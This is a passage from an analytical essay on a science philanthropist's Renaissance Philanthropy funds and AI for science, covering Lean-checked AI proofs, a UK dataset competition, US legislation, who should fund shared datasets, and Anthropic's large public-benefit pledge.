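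The fund says it supports projects that "no one academic or industry lab has the incentive to do". After the events of 2026, that is hard to believe of AI for mathematics as a whole. In October, OpenAI posted hundreds of manuscripts written by one of its models, and 719 remained after it withdrew three, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). In November, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with the company's model Claude. Companies had good reason to work on famous problems because solving them advertises their models. Companies may also have already achieved what some of the fund's grants were meant to achieve. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with computer-checkable proof code, as the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked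 in Lean* (November 2026), and producing such code is close to what the EPFL team set out to make possible.

The fund's claim holds up better for the tools. The Riemann proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for human referees to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). If Anthropic had checked the proof with private software, other mathematicians would have had to trust the company. A checker that nobody owns is useful to every AI company, but each can leave its upkeep to others, just as each farmer can with the forecast.

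The case supports only the claim that donors helped maintain something which turned out to matter a great deal. It does not make the proofs their achievement. Lean began at Microsoft in 2013, and volunteers had been building Mathlib for years before Gerko's gift. Nobody has shown that the proofs would have come later, or been harder to check, without his money.

Companies can also be pushed into paying for shared work. On 15 October, the Simons Foundation (2026), which funds basic science, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians cope with AI, partly by paying them to evaluate research that AI has produced. OpenAI pledged $5 million of this after a backlash from mathematicians, according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). The companies contributed only once the large number of new proofs had become a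 problem for other people. Gerko's gift came more than a year earlier, the kind of timing that Garg thinks donors are good for. Gerko isn't a complete outsider to the industry, though. A headline on the news page of XTX Markets describes the firm as "striking gold with Anthropic".

### Public benefits and philanthropy itself

Garg has said much less about his organisation's fund for using AI to improve the delivery of public benefits. His only known remark on it, one sentence to ChinaTalk in 2025, named no budget or leader. The subject suits his argument, since the people who most need help with a benefits claim offer little profit to a software company. But he wants people to judge a fund by its goal and deadline, and he gave neither for this one.

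Overhang, a 2026 project, applies his argument to philanthropy. It aims to speed up giving with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Faster giving may soon be useful, since there could be much more money to put to good use. *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, suggests that fortunes made in AI could produce some of the largest charitable sums since the era of Andrew Carnegie.

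In 2025, Garg said his office used AI to automate some of its grant reporting, write background research on a possible topic and suggest researchers who might apply for funding, including a few his staff hadn't thought of. He said it was "still far away" from helping with anything important and was poor at telling him what he needed to know about particular people. Models have improved a lot since then, so his assessment may be out of date.

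He also couldn't easily write down what he does. About twenty minutes into a conversation, he will ask a scientist why the field is stuck on some point and realise that a particular dataset might solve the problem. New staff learn this by sitting in on his calls. In 2026, he suggested to Williams that researchers could keep an "open notebook" of their ideas, current projects and past experiments. An agent could discover their work by reading thousands of these notebooks, far more than he could cover by phone. However, scientists compete to publish first, and many would hesitate to post their best unfinished ideas where a rival's agent could read them.

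Garg also has to vouch for the projects he finds. He says that donors hold back partly because they are afraid of getting stuck with a commitment, and that they want serious people to stand behind a recommendation and take the blame if it goes wrong. An AI agent could draft the recommendation in an afternoon, but Garg or someone like him would still have to take responsibility for it.

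## Partnerships between governments and donors, and the objections to them

Garg usually describes donors acting first and government following some years later, but the two sometimes work on the same programme at the same time. They then have to settle who sets the priorities, who pays and who picks the winners. Garg told ChinaTalk in 2025 that Renaissance Philanthropy had a partnership with the British government to develop the country's research system, and that he wanted similar ones elsewhere.

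### The British dataset competition

The best-documented partnership on AI is a competition for scientific dataset ideas. It grew out of the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025), which directs up to £137 million to the use of AI in research. Ministers chose five priority fields: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies. They wanted more successes like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind had trained it on the Protein Data Bank, an open archive that researchers had been adding to since 1971, with 172,816 structures by 2020. The government argued that materials science and neuroscience have no equivalent of AlphaFold because they have no comparable archive.

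The science department, DSIT, therefore promised to find and develop other valuable datasets, starting with a call for proposals run with Renaissance Philanthropy. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Science Datasets* sets out the rules. DSIT advised on the priority areas, while Renaissance Philanthropy ran the competition and awarded the prizes. Anyone in the world could enter by 10 January 2026 if they had at least one British collaborator. In four pages, applicants had to explain why nobody had built the dataset already, who could build it, what it would cost and who would look after it. They also had to name an early result that would justify spending more. The application resembles Garg's conversations with scientists about their dream datasets.

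The prizes totalled at most £62,500, less than 0.05% of the money in the government's strategy. Up to 25 first-round winners were to get £500 each, and up to ten of them were to get another £5,000 each after developing their plans with Renaissance Philanthropy's help. (The organisation's FAQ lists the first prize as £250.) Because £5,000 is too little to build a dataset, the main benefit was help in finding partners and funders, and a chance to get the government's attention. DSIT said that the opportunities it found this way would partly guide its wider plans for research data.

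The government chose the fields and let a private nonprofit look at the ideas first. This gave the nonprofit only modest power, because ministers can still ignore the winners. The call promised no money for the most expensive step, building a winning dataset, and it isn't clear whether any winner has since found funding.

Renaissance Philanthropy also has programmes with SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, and with Japan's Cabinet Office.

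The closest American counterpart to the British strategy is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads it and is supposed to join the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research. The government sets the priorities and owns much of the equipment and data, so donors have less to offer than they did in Britain. Universities and science funders attended a summit on the mission in February 2026, but it isn't clear whether Renaissance Philanthropy took part.

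### Lobbying instead

Jordan Schneider used rough numbers when he asked Garg why he didn't lobby Congress full time. If Garg could raise the chance of science getting an extra $10 billion a year by 5 percentage points, his lobbying would be worth $500 million a year on average. That is nearly four times what Renaissance Philanthropy's programmes raised annually in their first two years. Lobbying would match his fundraising if it raised the chance by only about 1.3 percentage points.

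Nobody knows whether one more advocate improves the odds by 1.3 points or by almost nothing. Many organisations already do this work. The Association of American Universities, for example, says it has urged Congress to fund AI research infrastructure. Garg's answer is that lobbying was crowded and recruiting donors wasn't, which implies that one more person would add more by recruiting donors. Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts in January 2026 without his full-time help, which is consistent with his answer but doesn't show how much any of the lobbying mattered.

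The other half of his answer is weaker because it depends on his donors being new, and at least one of them, the Walton Family Foundation, isn't.

Garg also told ChinaTalk that the two jobs overlap, because a successful programme gives him something to show policymakers. Schneider liked this idea and imagined a reformed NSF expanding the best of Garg's projects ten or a hundred times over. If that happened regularly, a dollar donated to such projects could achieve more than a dollar spent on lobbying.

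### Do governments take up what donors start?

Garg gave a recent example, saying that people could see "echoes" of ideas he had funded in "the new Heinrich legislation" on speeding up science with AI. He was probably referring to the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP), which Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, launched in June 2025. The project aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030.

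At that point the initiative wasn't legislation, and the senators were still asking the public for proposals, according to *Heinrich, Rounds Seeking Public Input on Initiative to Accelerate Advancements*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office. The first bill came more than a year later, on 15 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026). *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Expedite Scientific Research on Diseases*, from Senator Mike Rounds's office, describes a bill that would set up an Energy Department pilot to collect samples from unusual locations, catalogue them and sequence their genomes.

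A public programme to build a biological dataset for AI is the kind of thing Garg likes, but many others like it too. SPARC, a group that campaigns for open access to research, counted more than 70 organisations behind ASAP. "Echoes" is a fair word for what Garg heard, but it doesn't imply that his grants produced the bill.

An idea is also not necessarily good just because senators adopt it. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part of the Biden administration, welcomed the initiative but objected to its main goal. In *Ten times faster is not 10 times better* (2025), she warned that simply going faster would worsen existing weaknesses in American research. The same criticism could be made of Garg, since one of his standard questions to scientists is how their field could go "faster, bigger, better". Researchers at Princeton, in their *Response to ASAP Request for Information*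 (2025), praised the senators for wanting to measure scientific progress and understand what holds it up. A funder who skips that step could spend a lot of money speeding up a part of research that wasn't causing the delay.

Focused research organisations, such as the team behind Lean, are a better test because Garg helped to create a specific organisation, Convergent Research, to put the model into practice. Adam Marblestone had proposed the model in a paper. Garg told ChinaTalk in 2024 that people found the idea much easier to grasp once a few teams existed. Scientists began to propose their own, and Marblestone soon had a list of 300.

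The UK government named focused research organisations as one of its models for large research teams that would combine public, private and philanthropic money. In December 2025, NSF announced Tech Labs, a programme for full-time research teams working outside the usual university structure. These are the strongest signs that donors can change how governments fund science. In both cases, the government adopted the type of organisation rather than a particular team's work.

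The case for this model lacks a record of results. A list of 300 ideas shows that scientists want this kind of money, which was already fairly clear. Judging whether the model works would require knowing how many teams finished their tool or dataset on time, and how many other scientists then used it. Lean's team has attracted an impressive number of users, but it is only one team.

Sometimes the money that follows an early grant is private. Garg's organisation at the time gave early grants for enhanced rock weathering, which involves spreading crushed rock on fields to fertilise them and absorb carbon dioxide. He told ChinaTalk that hardly anyone had heard of it, and that within a few years the payments company Stripe was supporting it. Garg can count those grants as catalytic funding too, but the theory is harder to prove wrong if almost any later funder counts as evidence of success.

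### Who should pay for shared datasets

Garg often asks donors to pay for datasets, but Dorothy Chou of Google DeepMind thinks this is mainly the government's job. Google DeepMind and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, launched a funding strategy for AI in science alongside a $30 million competition run in partnership with Garg's organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy. Tom Kalil asked Chou who should fund what in an interview for Renaissance Philanthropy's *Funding the Future of Science*.

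Chou thinks government should provide foundational datasets, shared infrastructure and training for scientists, because everyone benefits from these and no investor can capture the returns. She says public funders have "largely abdicated this role" in recent years. She thinks donors are most useful where a project is too applied for a basic research grant and too uncertain for a venture capitalist. Her main example is testing AI predictions. A model may identify a promising molecule in minutes, but someone still has to make and test it, and each experiment can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

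Garg wouldn't dispute Chou's economics, since he criticises NIH's grants for leaving such datasets out. They differ over what a donor should do in the meantime, though Chou is less strict about this than she first sounds. In the same interview, she listed open data among the neglected things that Google's strategy is meant to attract money to.

The Protein Data Bank supports her view. It took almost half a century to become the archive that made AlphaFold possible, while a philanthropic fund lasts three to five years. A five-year fund that started the archive in 1971 would have needed nine successors. The archive also needed common formats and somebody to enforce them year after year, which is work that rarely excites a new donor.

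A recent British case supports the same conclusion. OpenBind is a consortium that produces data on how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Global Relay's *UK investing in “strategic” AI capabilities* reports that the government's Sovereign AI Unit gave it an initial £8 million. That is about 130 times the maximum prize money in the dataset competition, and no donor had to prove the idea first. The law firm CMS says markets struggle to provide shared assets of this kind, and the unit has made them one of its priorities.

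But donors do sometimes pay for upkeep. In May 2026, Biohub and Wellcome, two large funders of biomedical science, put $20 million into a fund to maintain and improve the free software that scientists rely on, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026). Much of this software already exists and has users, so the donors are doing almost the opposite of going first. They are paying to keep it going because nobody else has taken it over.

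The sensible compromise is for donors to pay for the design and a small pilot, and for government to pay for the full dataset and its maintenance. The British competition follows this pattern when it asks applicants what result would justify more money and who would host the data. But the compromise works only if the government then funds its part. A half-finished dataset in an abandoned format is worth very little, so before paying for the pilot, a careful donor would want to know which agency might take over the dataset.

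### The new AI fortunes

All of this assumes that donors have far less money than governments, and AI is starting to change that. In October 2026, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, put the initial 5% at $48 billion, based on the company's latest valuation at the time.

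Spread evenly over ten years, the $48 billion fund would provide $4.8 billion a year. That would add about 2.5% to the roughly $194 billion the federal government commits to research and development each year.

But the $48 billion figure is already out of date. Anthropic went public on 19 November and finished its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that price the 5% is worth $87.5 billion, or $8.75 billion a year. That yearly amount is 4.5% of the federal total and about half of what foundations and other nonprofits now spend on research at American universities and institutes.

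The fund is only part of what Anthropic and its people have promised. According to The New Indian Express, the company says that about a fifth of its shares will go to public benefit when the fund is combined with the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity and a scheme that matches employees' donations. A fifth of $1.75 trillion is $350 billion, which over ten years would be $35 billion a year, more than the $30.5 billion in cuts to science that the Trump administration proposed for 2026.

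Garg said in 2025 that there was "no world" in which philanthropy could fill the gap. In theory it now could, but he is still likely to be right, because most of this money probably won't go to research. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours causes such as global health and AI safety. The company has suggested that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people, and it cited AI's effect on jobs as an example of a problem to work on. The shares could also lose much of their value before anyone sells them.

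### Who gave donors the right?

Control over the money matters more as gifts get larger. Anthropic set up its fund as a limited liability company that it wholly owns. Unlike an ordinary foundation, the fund will not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish its tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told AFP that the decisions therefore stay with the company and that "transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has promised to report on what the fund does and not to use its equity for lobbying or political giving. Pillai calls this sort of philanthropy reputation management by companies that expect to put people out of work.

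Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, makes the general case against donor power in his book *Just Giving* (2018). He argues that a big foundation lets a rich person shape public life without answering to voters or customers, and that other taxpayers help pay for it because gifts are tax-deductible in the United States. But he would keep foundations, because he thinks they can justify themselves by running long, risky experiments that neither politicians nor companies would support, then letting the public decide, through its government, whether to adopt the results.

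This is very close to Garg's theory, but it adds a condition. Garg sees a government taking over a project as a sign that the donor's money achieved a lot, while Reich thinks the takeover is also what makes the donor's influence acceptable. The British dataset competition does well by this standard because elected ministers chose the fields and can refuse to build the winning datasets. A project that passes from a donor to an industry does less well because no public body has to approve it.

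Garg's fund model deals with part of the problem, since donors can't pick the grantees. But donors still decide which goals get money. If no rich person cares about a subject, it won't have a fund, however much it matters to other people.

Some foundations think donors should spend first on deciding how society will govern AI. In October 2025, the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network announced Humanity AI, in which ten foundations committed $500 million over five years. MacArthur argues that a handful of companies are making choices about AI that will affect everybody, and that the public needs a say in them. There is a good argument for doing this early, because the rules for a system are harder to change once schools and employers depend on it.

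Garg's programmes mostly focus on applications of AI. He has no known public position on how governments should regulate the most powerful AI models, or on the risk that these models could cause a catastrophe. Neither subject came up when he explained his AI work to ChinaTalk in 2025. He may simply think that other people know more about them.

Garg's own reasoning supports taking governance seriously, though. He wants donors to pay for useful work that nobody else will fund, and companies have much more reason to build a popular tutor than to fund independent researchers who might find fault with their models. The best opposing argument is based on Reich's worry about power. A few schools that waste time on a donor's bad tutor can stop using it, but everybody has to obey a bad law drafted by people a donor paid, including those who have never heard of the donor.
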